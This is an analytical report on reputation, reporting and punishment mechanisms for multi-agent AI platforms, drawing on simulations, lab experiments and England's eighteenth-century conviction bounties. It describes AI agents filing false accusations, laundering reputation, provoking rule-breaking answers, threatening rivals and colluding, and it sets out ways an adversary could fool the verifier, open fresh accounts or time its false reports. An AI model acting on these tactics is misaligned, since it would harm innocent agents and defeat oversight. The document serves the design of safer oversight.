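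If every false report counts three times as much but the weight does not escalate, an agent can still keep making false reports, though it now needs six true reports for each false one: (2 + 6)/(3 + 6 + 3) is again 2/3. Under EscRepVote, the agent needs six true reports to offset the first false one, another 12 for the second and another 18 for the third, so it cannot continue indefinitely with any fixed ratio of true to false reports.

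An agent that files 100 reports without ever letting its reputation drop below 2/3 could include 33 false ones under RepVote, 14 under the fixed triple penalty and 5 under EscRepVote. These figures are this reference's own calculations from the paper's formulas.

However, EscRepVote doesn't distinguish a launderer from an honest agent that sometimes makes mistakes. The paper proves that any agent with a constant share of rejected reports, however small, ends up with a reputation of zero. By this reference's own calculation, an honest reporter that is right 95% of the time has a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Its reputation would end up much lower than a newcomer's only because it had been reporting for so long. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to reveal this.

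One remedy is to forget old mistakes. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a reputation service for AI agents in which ratings lose half their weight every three days. Forgetting also helps offenders. In their simulations, the service usually caught agents that behaved well at first and badly later, but as the evidence faded, other agents began using them again until new bad ratings exposed them. *Internet 3.0* (2025), a proposal for ranking agents, instead tolerates minor discrepancies in what agents report and penalises only serious misreporting.

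The six valid reports needed to recover under EscRepVote are also hard to earn, because an agent whose reputation has fallen to 1/3 can't trigger a check with a single report. If it alone reports a real violation, the verifier may never check, and the agent then gets no credit. It has to report the same target again or wait for others to do so.

Chard and colleagues found a similar problem. When simulated agents chose their partners at random, the system identified liars perfectly. When the agents refused to deal with anyone rated below a cutoff, the system stopped receiving new evidence about those they excluded, and a combined measure of detection accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.07.

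### How the five mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by normalized AUC (area under the curve). After each round, they measured the share of violators removed so far (the true positive rate) and the share of compliant agents removed so far (the false positive rate). They plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The score is the area under the resulting curve divided by the area that random removal would give over the same range of false positive rates. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better.

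For example, suppose a mechanism's curve runs in a straight line from zero to the point where it has removed 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. The area under the curve is 0.06. Random removal over that range has an area of 0.02, so the score is 3. For any such straight line, the score is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Because the score measures how selective the removals are, a mechanism that removed 3% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would also score 3, even though many more violators would remain.

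The best score in each row is in bold.

| Setting and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, abuse ordered | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
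| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, abuse ordered | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
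| Fishing, abuse ordered | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Even a very small verifier helped. Checked beat Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and tied with it in the other.

Backfire performed best in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at abuse or ordered it. Bad agents in those settings filed so many false reports that they were removed. But against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot competition, Backfire scored 0.72, the lowest of any mechanism and worse than random removal. Good agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the verifier sometimes rejects sound ones. Backfire removes the reporter in either case. In marketing with agents told to win, Backfire had removed about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end, but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

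EscRepVote came first in only four of the 12 settings, but it was first or second in 11 and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it when the designer doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computation than Checked in eight settings, though it used 71% more in the worst one.

Its protection of innocent agents is still limited. If violators and compliant agents were equally numerous and the curve were straight, a score of 1.77 would mean that 36% of the agents removed were innocent. At EscRepVote's highest score, 4.47, the share would be 18%. (The calculation is this reference's own.)

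Small gaps in the table mean little. The researchers also tested EscRepVote with different values of *k*, using four seeds instead of eight. Even with *k* unchanged at 3, its score against fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. With chatbot agents told to win, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as *k* rose from 1 to 7, a pattern the researchers attribute to chance. Many of the differences between mechanisms are smaller than this variation. EscRepVote avoided bad results in all 12 settings, which is better evidence than its rank in any one of them.

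The scoring also puts mechanisms that remove agents early at a disadvantage. An agent counts as a violator if it breaks a rule at any time in the run, but it can't break one after the platform removes it. Early removals are therefore more likely to count as mistakes.

### Attacks that the simulations leave out

A reporter's reputation depends on how often the verifier agrees with it. The verifier can be wrong, and it reads a reason written by the reporter. An agent that learned to write persuasive false accusations would get innocent rivals removed and earn credit for a valid report each time, so neither reputation nor escalation would stop it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the verifier directly, but leave this out of their threat model. The agents in their simulations never trained against the verifier, and Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector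 worked well only until an agent trained against it.

The proofs about laundering assume that an agent sticks to a fixed mixture of true and false reports. An adaptive agent could file 18 true reports and then two false ones without its reputation ever dropping below 2/3. It could also save its false reports for the last rounds, when a ruined reputation no longer matters. Under Backfire, it would at least risk its remaining income.

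The analysis leaves out coordination as well. Two agents whose reputations have each fallen to 1/3 can together trigger a check. That alone only wastes computation, because the verifier still has to find the target guilty, but repeated checks give it more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly upholds 5% of false reports, independently each time. If 14 agents took turns to accuse the same innocent rival, one per round, they would have a 51% chance of removing it, and none would have filed more than one false report. (The error rate is invented, and the calculation is this reference's own. A real verifier would probably repeat its verdicts more consistently, which would lower the figure.)

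In a few cases, Ye and Steinhardt saw fine-tuned bad agents send private messages asking others to report a third agent, or threaten to report a competitor. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recent incidents have borne out earlier warnings that groups of agents could collude.

Without a verifier, coordinated accusers could do much more damage. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that follow fixed rules and are judged by their pooled ratings of one another. Some agents gave every peer the lowest rating. They caused almost no false positives while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, nearly all honest agents were judged bad. Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's populations were bad, so a simple vote on guilt would have been close to that point of failure.

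Agents also must not be able to escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Under EscRepVote, an agent with one false report needs six valid ones to get its reputation back to 2/3, but a new account would start at 2/3. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a protocol for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on blockchains. The paper found widespread signs of "Sybil" manipulation, in which one party poses as many, on all three blockchains studied. *Internet 3.0* proposes giving new identities little influence at first. If EscRepVote did the same, a newcomer's true report could no longer trigger a check by itself.

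### A bonus for verified reports

Reports in these simulations were voluntary and sparse, so many violations may have gone unreported. Ye and Steinhardt suggest paying small bonuses for reports that the verifier upholds. This would be a bounty that uses the verifier's verdict as the violation label. They have not tested the idea, and they warn that it would create new opportunities for abuse.

The effect would depend on what an agent loses when its report is rejected. Under Checked it loses nothing, so any bonus would make it profitable to report everyone and collect whenever the verifier made a mistake.

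Under Backfire, a small bonus might not be enough to encourage reporting. With 16 marketing agents, equal votes and ten rounds to go, a successful report gains the reporter about 2.7 votes over those rounds, and a rejected one loses it 40. By this reference's own calculation, an agent that was 80% sure of a violation would need a bonus of more than 7.3 votes, nearly two rounds' income, for reporting to increase its expected votes.

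EscRepVote falls between the two. A false report would not immediately reduce the agent's income, but it would make later bonuses harder to earn. The agent's reputation would therefore be worth money, though less and less as the run neared its end.

Ye and Steinhardt also suggest compulsory reviews, in which an agent must occasionally assess another chosen at random. This would produce more reports without a bonus, and the reviewer couldn't choose to target a rival, though it could still lie about a rival it was randomly assigned.

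A bonus would also reward agents for provoking violations. In the chatbot competition, some bad agents sent their opponents misleading messages meant to draw out weak or rule-breaking answers. One told its opponent to say that the United States should admit no more immigrants. If the opponent complied, the sender might already win the match or get the opponent removed, and with a bonus it could also be paid for reporting the answer. The verifier checks only the target's own actions, so it would miss the message that prompted the answer.

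## Punishing on doubtful evidence: public-goods experiments with noisy monitoring

Ye and Steinhardt's platform removed an agent only if the verifier gave the accusation its top score. Economists have studied punishment on weaker evidence in two sets of laboratory experiments, where people could punish one another after seeing a sometimes false signal of what each had contributed to a public good. People punished even though the signals could be wrong. When the signals were poor, groups that could punish usually earned no more than groups that could not, and sometimes earned less.

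### Signals that are wrong a tenth or half of the time

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports a public goods game played by 192 people in groups of four. Each round, every player receives 20 units and decides how many to put into a common pool. Each unit contributed pays 0.4 units to every player in the group, so the contributor loses a net 0.6 units and the group as a whole gains 0.6.

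Players then receive 10 more units, which they can keep or spend on punishment. Punishers receive no bounty, and each unit they spend takes three from the target, so the group loses four.

Before punishing, each player saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed. In the noisy conditions, this figure was correct either 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise it was a random wrong number from 0 to 20. Each player got a separate figure, so three players could see three different contributions for the same person. Players knew how accurate the figures were. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, but player labels changed every round, so nobody could follow another player's record.

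| Signals correct | Punishment allowed | Average contribution | Chances to punish that players took | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 35.3 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 35.5 |

(The two earnings figures of 35.5 are this reference's own calculations from the published contributions and punishments. The bottom row comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.)

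In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, players punished twice as often with the least accurate signals as with perfect ones, though slightly less harshly each time. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they were less sure.

Part of the increase probably came from false signals. When half of the signals are wrong, a player who contributes everything has a 27.5% chance of appearing to any one observer to have given half or less (this reference's own calculation). Once the researchers controlled for the gap between the signal and the punisher's own contribution, the overall effect of noise was no longer significant. When signals were unreliable, players reacted less strongly to very low ones but punished small apparent shortfalls more.

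For each punishment point they received, targets who had contributed less than average gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while those who had contributed the average or more gave about 0.5 less. Grechenig and colleagues found that these reactions did not differ significantly between noise levels, and concluded that wrongful sanctions do as much damage even when everyone knows mistakes are likely. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this, and the point estimate for the noisiest condition implies that the damage there was less than half as large.

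With the least accurate signals, contributions were 2.5 units higher when players could punish, but the increase was not significant. By this report's calculation, the extra contributions earned each player 1.5 units a round, while punishment used up 5.5.

Even 10% noise removed much of the benefit of punishment. Contributions stayed almost as high as with perfect signals, but players kept spending on punishment. In the last five rounds, groups with perfect signals achieved 69% of the possible gain from cooperating, compared with 44% at 10% noise and about 35% where nobody could punish. The difference between 44% and 35% was not significant.

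### False records over fifty rounds

Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to leave groups better off, since they bear its cost before they benefit from better behaviour. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), Ambrus and Greiner therefore ran a similar game for 50 rounds, with 339 people in groups of three. Each player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid 10 tokens to every member of the group.

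Everyone then saw the same public record. It always showed "no contribution" for a player who had kept the tokens, but in the noisy conditions it also showed this for 10% of those who had contributed. The only errors were therefore false accusations. Under regular punishment, each token spent on punishing removed three from the target, but no more than the target had earned that round. Under strong punishment, each token removed six, with no such limit.

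| | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
| Contribution, noisy records | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Net earnings, accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Net earnings, noisy records | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

Harsher punishment raised group earnings when records were accurate. When records were noisy, groups earned less with regular punishment than with no punishment, and about the same with strong punishment as with none. The evidence for the loss under regular punishment is mixed, because a regression found it significant but a direct comparison of group averages did not (p = 0.32). Earnings had levelled off by the second half, so a longer game would probably not have helped.

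When monitoring was noisy, contributors with a false record received about 7% of punishment points under regular punishment and about 20% under strong punishment. Contributors with a correct record received a further 12% and 29%, respectively. Players also punished contributors when all records were accurate. These percentages are this reference's own estimates from the published averages.

Punished contributors became less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker when their record was false, perhaps because they could see that the punisher had been misled. Players in the Bonn experiment could not know this because each observer's signal was private. A designer might therefore reduce the harm from mistaken punishment by showing punished agents the label that led to it.

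### Why compliance makes an alarm less reliable

Falsely accused players received a larger share of the punishment when punishment was strong, even though the error rate was the same, because more players contributed. Under regular punishment, about 48% of players contributed and about 8% of "no contribution" records were false. Under strong punishment, about 80% contributed and about 29% of "no contribution" records were false.

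The same happens with any detector whose error rates stay fixed. Suppose one catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of innocent agents. Among 1,000 agents, it would produce these results (this reference's own calculations, like the others below that combine this detector with the berry game's payoffs):

| Violators | Violators flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Chance that a flagged agent is guilty |
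|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 0.08 |

If a monitor flags 90% of violators and 10% of innocent agents, and half the agents violate the rule, an enforcer that punishes every flagged agent is right nine times in ten. If enforcement then cuts violations to 5%, about two-thirds of the sanctions fall on innocent agents. The rule deters as well as before, because breaking it still raises an agent's chance of a sanction from 10% to 90%.

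The effect of a bounty here depends on what determines the violation label. If the label is the detector's flag, the enforcer will keep punishing every flagged agent. If the label comes from a later check that establishes the truth, an enforcer with the berry game's break-even probability of 57% would stop acting on flags once fewer than about 13% of agents were violating. Violations could then rise until punishing was worthwhile again, so this enforcer could not keep compliance much above 87%.

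A larger bounty would keep punishment profitable for longer. But for punishment to pay when only 5% of agents violate, the designer would have to raise the bounty from 35 to more than 62. That is well above 51, the level at which pairs of agents can profit by taking turns to offend and punish.

### The enforcer's threshold and the group's

The break-even probability resembles a legal standard of proof. In American civil cases, the plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which federal judges in one survey put at about 90% on average. William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a similar figure. If a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad as a missed one, punishing is justified above 10/11, or 91%. Benjamin Franklin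 preferred a hundred to one, which gives 99%. (The conversions to percentages are this reference's own.)

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that a standard of proof should not be based only on the probability of guilt. Doctors don't withhold a treatment just because the patient is less than 50% likely to need it. An immunisation may be worthwhile for someone with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the disease, if the disease is bad enough and the injection is cheap and safe.

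For rules that aim to prevent harm, Kaplow compares two effects of accepting slightly weaker evidence. It deters some harmful acts, because offenders face a higher expected sanction. It also "chills" some harmless ones, because innocent people face a higher risk of being punished by mistake. At the best threshold, the two effects balance:

harmful acts deterred × (harm − benefit to the offender) = harmless acts chilled × benefit to the person who would have done them.

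In his example, punishing on weaker evidence raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. If each act does 300 of harm, preventing it yields a net benefit of 195. The expected sanction for harmless acts also rises, from 10 to 12, so each harmless act deterred means a lost benefit of about 11. By this reference's own calculation, deterring ten harmful acts would then justify deterring up to 177 harmless ones. If each harmful act did only 120 of harm, it would justify deterring about 14.

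This equation does not include the probability that a particular suspect is guilty. Kaplow points out that if deterrence were perfect, nobody would offend and every sanction would be a mistake. A high share of wrongful sanctions therefore does not prove that a group is punishing too much. That share matters to an enforcer whose payment depends on being right, and to anyone who objects to punishing the innocent for its own sake, but the group's losses depend on how the sanctions change behaviour.

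The equation leaves out the cost of sanctions because Kaplow's basic case involves fines, which only transfer money. In the Bonn experiment, each punishment point destroyed four units. A low contributor who received one gave about 0.7 units more next time, which was worth 0.43 units to the group. Even if that increase lasted, the group would need more than nine rounds of a ten-round game to recover the four units (this reference's own calculation). Punishing even a player who was certainly guilty was therefore hardly worthwhile unless the threat of punishment also kept others contributing.

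Kaplow shows that a stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful sanctions. When innocent people have less to fear, more of them do harmless things that look suspicious, and some will still be punished. A stricter standard also weakens deterrence, so where enforcers investigate only after harm has occurred, there will be more harm, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person.

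A designer should therefore work out how much enforcement is good for the group before setting the bounty and fines. Changing those payments moves the enforcer's threshold, but it doesn't change how much harm a violation does or how many useful acts a false accusation discourages.

### When the facts are clear but the rule is not

Sometimes everyone agrees on what an agent did but not on whether it was a violation. The Bonn game had no stated rule about how much to give, so players could disagree about whether someone who contributed 12 of 20 units was free-riding. Ambrus and Greiner avoided this problem by letting players contribute either everything or nothing.

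Better monitoring doesn't settle a borderline case, because a second camera would only confirm that the player gave 12, not whether that broke the rule. An enforcer paid by bounty has to guess how the judge will rule, and it may learn the judge's habits instead of the rule's purpose. If the judge tends to side with accusers, the enforcer will earn bounties for punishing borderline acts, even harmless ones.

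Targets will also avoid permitted actions that fall close to an unclear boundary. Kaplow gives the examples of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits and firms that compete less aggressively for fear of antitrust law.

A designer could instead neither pay nor charge enforcers for sanctions in borderline cases, and have somebody make rulings on those cases that apply only to future acts. Enforcers would then have no reason to seek out borderline cases, and targets would learn where the line was before anyone punished them for crossing it. But agents could commit many borderline acts before the rulings came, which would be serious if those acts did real damage.

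### Larger fines and graded sanctions

Raising the enforcer's loss for a wrongful sanction protects innocent agents only by making the enforcer punish less often. The 115-point fine makes berry-game enforcers wait until they are 90% certain. Under that fine, an enforcer using the detector above would stop acting on flags once fewer than half the agents were violating.

Someone also has to find out afterwards which sanctions were wrongful. If an auditor can check only one in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large (1,150) to have the same average effect.

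Another option is to punish doubtful cases more lightly. The players in Bonn did this to some extent, but Grechenig and colleagues argue that the evidence should lead to either the full sanction or none, because mild sanctions under noise barely correct offenders and still alienate cooperators. Ambrus and Greiner's results are consistent with this, since moderate punishment did worse than either no punishment or heavy punishment. But neither experiment compared a fixed penalty with one that falls as doubt rises, and Ambrus and Greiner made punishment harsher and removed its upper limit at the same time.

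People may respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which one person can take from another and a third can punish. The quality of the evidence affected how often the third person punished, but the size of the sanction and the harm done did not. Potential takers responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to how severe it would be. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of severity in Ambrus and Greiner's game, where the same people met repeatedly and could learn from being punished.

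The learning agents of Tang and colleagues grade punishment by the seriousness of the act, using a network trained to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt them most. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that gave nothing received the full penalty, one that gave 0.1 received 79% of it, one that gave 0.2 received 70%, and a full contributor received none. The agents see each action correctly, so the size of the penalty reflects how harmful the action was rather than how sure anyone is that it happened.

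The same method also punishes less when punishment isn't working. If *m* − 1 past periods count and punishment failed to reduce the target's defections in *k* of them, the agent punishes the next defection with probability

1 − *k*/(*m* − 1).

Two failures in four periods would therefore halve the chance of punishment. This saves money on opponents that never change, but it also lets an agent escape punishment by refusing to reform. If a noisy detector flagged an innocent agent 10% of the time whatever the agent did, the flags would never decrease, and the formula would normally count this as failure. Punishment of the innocent agent would gradually stop, but so would punishment of a violator that kept offending at a steady rate.

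### A second opinion, or no sanction

Requiring two detectors to agree cuts wrongful sanctions to a tenth without weakening deterrence, if their errors are independent. If both have the error rates above, together they flag 81% of violators and only 1% of innocent agents. Deterrence is unchanged because the gap between those two rates is still 80 percentage points. When 5% of agents violate, an agent flagged by both detectors is 81% likely to be guilty, up from 32% with one detector. With the berry game's payoffs, punishing such agents would benefit the punisher on average until violations fell below about 1.6%.

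The two detectors' false alarms need to be independent. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, an agent flagged twice would be only 46% likely to be guilty. Two copies of one language model, or two models trained on the same labels, could easily share that many mistakes.

The players in Bonn had independent signals but could not compare them. Even when each signal was right only half the time, two observers who saw the same figure for a player could have been 95% sure it was correct, because two random errors rarely match (this reference's own calculation). However, the observers would have had to report honestly, and a bounty would give them a reason to misreport.

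Ambrus and Greiner (2015), in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting raised both cooperation and earnings compared with individual punishment, whether or not monitoring was noisy. It mainly prevented players from punishing contributors, so it helped more by restraining bad motives than by improving the evidence. Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, report that giving one player the sole power to punish also stopped the punishment of contributors but did not increase cooperation.

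Without better evidence, the remaining option is not to punish. Grechenig and colleagues recommend high standards of proof even where that rules out sanctions, and in their noisiest condition players earned about 4 units more per round without punishment. But a group that relies on deterrence can't abstain too often. Sousa (2010) found that the option to punish did not sustain cooperation when punishments were unlikely to be carried out. A doubtful flag could instead trigger a further check, which would take extra resources but still give violators reason to worry.

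### Learned enforcers and noisy labels

There seems to be no published experiment in which learning agents earn a bounty for punishing while the labels that identify violations are wrong at a known rate. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents decide whether to punish based on what the target actually did. Vinitsky and colleagues used imperfect classifiers, but they could not say how often the labels were wrong because they had no independent definition of a violation.

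Earlier work trained agents to deal with uncertainty about their partners' behaviour. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) had agents decide whether to cooperate based on their own past rewards, without needing to see what their partner had done. This worked in a large class of games. However, the agents responded by withdrawing cooperation rather than imposing a separate sanction, and nobody paid them for being right. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that outcomes alone can mislead and that intentions matter too.

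In the closest recent test, Tang and colleagues checked their own method by replacing the trained network that identifies defections with a random one, so punishments were based on meaningless verdicts. The agents' combined reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and from 439 to 61 in a foraging game with 12 agents. This shows that a useless detector ruins the scheme, but not what a 10% error rate would do.

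A researcher could test this in the berry game by marking 90% of the agents that eat a taboo berry and 10% of those that eat a permitted one, then paying enforcers a bounty only for punishing guilty agents. If the enforcers learned to follow their incentives, they should punish marked agents early in training and stop once few of them were guilty, after which violations should return. Paying the bounty for every marked target should keep violations low, but enforcers would punish more and more innocent agents.

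## Provoking offences to collect the reward: England's payments per conviction

Better evidence protects targets that have kept the rules, but not targets that break a rule because an enforcer arranged it, since even a perfectly accurate check will find a violation. England ran a bounty scheme with this weakness for 125 years, and some of the people who collected the bounties also organised the crimes.

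### Forty pounds for a conviction

In the late seventeenth century, England relied on the public to catch and prosecute criminals, but victims often preferred to settle privately or do nothing. Parliament responded in 1692 with *An Act for encourageing the apprehending of Highway Men* (Statutes of the Realm). From March 1693, anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction could claim £40 from the county sheriff by presenting a certificate from the trial judge. The captor could also keep the robber's horse, weapons and money, unless the robber had stolen them.

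Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, studied records of 2,251 rewards. They estimate that £40 was about what an artisan family spent in a year. Parliament later offered the same sum for convicting burglars, housebreakers and counterfeiters. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752, the Crown added £100 for street robberies in and around London, bringing the total to £140. Judges usually divided a reward among several people, and the median number in London was seven.

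The payment was a bounty, and the court's verdict served as the violation label. A full conviction led to payment in 94.7% of cases at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. It also carried a mandatory death sentence, although about half of those condemned in London between 1730 and 1790 received pardons.

If the jury convicted the defendant of a lesser offence, such as theft without violence, nobody received a reward. Witnesses therefore had a reason to make a crime sound worse than it was. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8% of defendants in highway robbery cases guilty of the full offence, compared with 32.6% of defendants overall. John Townshend, a police officer with over thirty years' experience at the Old Bailey, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers could often "turn the scale" when the evidence was evenly balanced, and that profit gave them a reason to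 do it.

### Framed men and recruited robbers

The rewards attracted thief-takers, who caught thieves and recovered stolen goods for a fee. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, was responsible for as many as 150 prosecutions between 1714 and 1724. Clayton and Shoemaker describe how Wild, and later a gang led by Stephen McDaniel, turned from thief-taking to "thief-making", staging crimes and having innocent men convicted of them.

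London Lives, an online history of the city in the eighteenth century, describes two of the McDaniel gang's cases. In the first, McDaniel, John Berry and Mary Jones accused Joshua Kidden of robbing Jones. The authorities hanged Kidden in February 1754. He maintained his innocence to the end, and even the prison chaplain believed him.

The second case exposed the gang. In August 1754 Joseph Cox, a high constable, arrested McDaniel, Berry and two other men at the Kent Assizes, the county's criminal court. He charged them with conspiring to prosecute Peter Kelly and John Ellis for robbery in order to collect the reward. Cox wrote in *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions* (1756) that he first seized the gang's agent, Blee, and kept him hidden from the others.

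London Lives calls the case against Kelly and Ellis a false prosecution, but the full title of a later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, accuses the gang of "procuring two boys to commit a robbery". The two descriptions imply different frauds. A truthful and well-informed court would have acquitted the boys if the gang had invented the robbery, but would have convicted them if the gang had talked them into committing one, and the gang would then have been entitled to the reward.

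A staged crime can also fall between the two. Suppose the apparent victim belongs to the gang and has agreed to hand over his purse. The robbers really threaten him and take it, but nobody loses anything against his will. Whether a check reports a violation then depends on whether it covers only the act or also who arranged it.

In February 1756 a jury at the Old Bailey convicted the four men of conspiracy. In June another jury convicted McDaniel, Berry and Jones of murdering Kidden by false testimony. The court sentenced them to death, but the authorities put them in the pillory instead, perhaps because officials doubted that "murder by perjury" was a valid charge, or feared that the gang would reveal how much they had known.

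When a rule was vague, an enforcer could collect a reward without lying or provoking anyone. In the mid-eighteenth century, the law also provided a reward of 5 shillings for arresting a vagrant, or 10 at the magistrate's discretion. A magistrate could label almost any poor person outside their home parish a vagrant. In the summer of 1757, one man collected £3 10s. for a group of arrests that included a sick woman who was "almost starved".

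### How much crime the rewards created

Historians disagree about how common thief-making was. London Lives concludes that the rewards encouraged crime instead of preventing it, and draws on the historian Ruth Paley, who thought the corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence of widespread corruption outside the Wild and McDaniel scandals. They do mention John Waller, who repeatedly prosecuted innocent men for robbery between 1730 and 1732, and one possible case of entrapment in 1732.

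The payment records support the more cautious view for the early years. Of 485 people who received a share of a reward in London between 1728 and 1733, 91.5% appear at only one of the 28 court sessions with surviving records. Most were victims or witnesses, not professionals. But by 1749–51, thief-takers and a new group of semi-official detectives took part in almost half of London's rewards.

Prosecutions for highway robbery were more than two-thirds higher when the extra £100 was on offer. Clayton and Shoemaker attribute this mainly to victims prosecuting when they would otherwise have let the matter drop. But the Crown also tended to offer the money when it believed robbery was increasing, and neither effect can be distinguished from manufactured crime in the figures.

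The number of exposed cases is a lower limit, because a successful provocation leaves the same court record as an ordinary robbery. A designer who looked only at how many sanctions passed verification would have the same problem. According to the title of the Hone pamphlet, the gang swore away seventy lives and received £1,720, exactly 43 payments of £40. The title gives no way to check either figure.

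The 1754 scandal did not end the payments. The government paid the £40 reward an average of 116.5 times a year in the two earlier periods that Clayton and Shoemaker sampled, and 299.6 times a year in 1780–84. Parliament abolished fixed rewards only in 1818, amid concern that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict, since the rewards made even true accusations harder to believe.

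### What provoking an offence is worth

The berry game's payoffs, described earlier, show when provocation would pay. All the calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own.

Suppose an enforcer can spend some time tempting another agent to eat a taboo berry. The target gives in with probability 0.5, and the enforcer then catches it with probability 0.8. With a net bounty of 15, the attempt is worth

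0.5 × 0.8 × 15 = 6.

If the enforcer could have used the time to eat one berry worth 4, it gains 2 by provoking the offence instead.

This assumes that the target would otherwise have complied. If it might have offended anyway, and the enforcer could have caught it just as easily, provocation adds less. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the target offends if left alone, *q*₁ the chance that it offends when provoked, *r* the chance of catching it, *g* the net bounty and *k* what the enforcer gives up to make the attempt. Provocation pays when

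(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*rg* > *k*.

If the target would have offended 30% of the time anyway, provocation adds only 0.2 × 0.8 × 15 = 2.4, less than the berry is worth. With these numbers, provocation is worthwhile only if the target would have offended less than about one time in six. An enforcer therefore gains most by provoking agents that usually keep the rules but can be tempted. Successful enforcement makes this problem worse because it leaves more of these agents and fewer spontaneous offenders to catch.

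A target that understood the odds would refuse the berry, because it would gain 4 points but face an 80% chance of losing 35, for an expected loss of 24. The enforcer therefore has to mislead the target about the risk, perhaps by staying out of sight, or make compliance harder, perhaps by eating all the permitted berries nearby.

### Confederates and strangers

With the berry game's payoffs, two agents that stage an offence and share the proceeds lose 16 points between them (4 + 15 − 35 = −16). A pair loses by staging an offence when the fine exceeds the net bounty plus the offender's gain. Under the same condition, an enforcer can't profitably bribe an informed target, because the bribe needed to cover the target's expected loss would exceed the enforcer's expected bounty.

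But this rule does not protect a stranger. The enforcer that tricks one still gains 15 points, and the stranger bears the whole 31-point loss. Raising the fine discourages confederates from offending for each other's benefit, but it does not reduce the enforcer's gain from tricking a stranger. English thief-takers faced an extreme version of these incentives. No accomplice would volunteer to hang for a share of £40, so a gang that wanted the reward had to get a stranger convicted.

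The 1692 Act also let a robber who was still at large earn a pardon for all his past robberies by giving information that convicted at least two others. The clause made no exception for a robber who had planned the crime or recruited the other two. The courts could also give such informers part of the reward. In 1730 John Wills testified against Richard Smith, his accomplice in a violent robbery, and received £30, nearly four times the median share that judges awarded from a £100 reward. A thief-maker could have used the same arrangement, though nothing suggests that Wills had set Smith up.

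In the berry game, an equivalent rule would reverse the result for confederates. Suppose one confederate persuades two strangers to eat taboo berries with it, then receives immunity for reporting them. If its partner catches both strangers, the pair gains 4 + 15 + 15 = 34 and pays no fine. A designer who offers leniency to informers should therefore deny it to any agent that started the offence.

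### Whether learning agents have done this

No experiment in the earlier sections shows an agent learning to provoke offences because a bounty made it profitable. The closest case is Ye and Steinhardt's chatbot competition, where some bad agents tried to draw rule-breaking answers out of their opponents, although there was no bounty for doing so.

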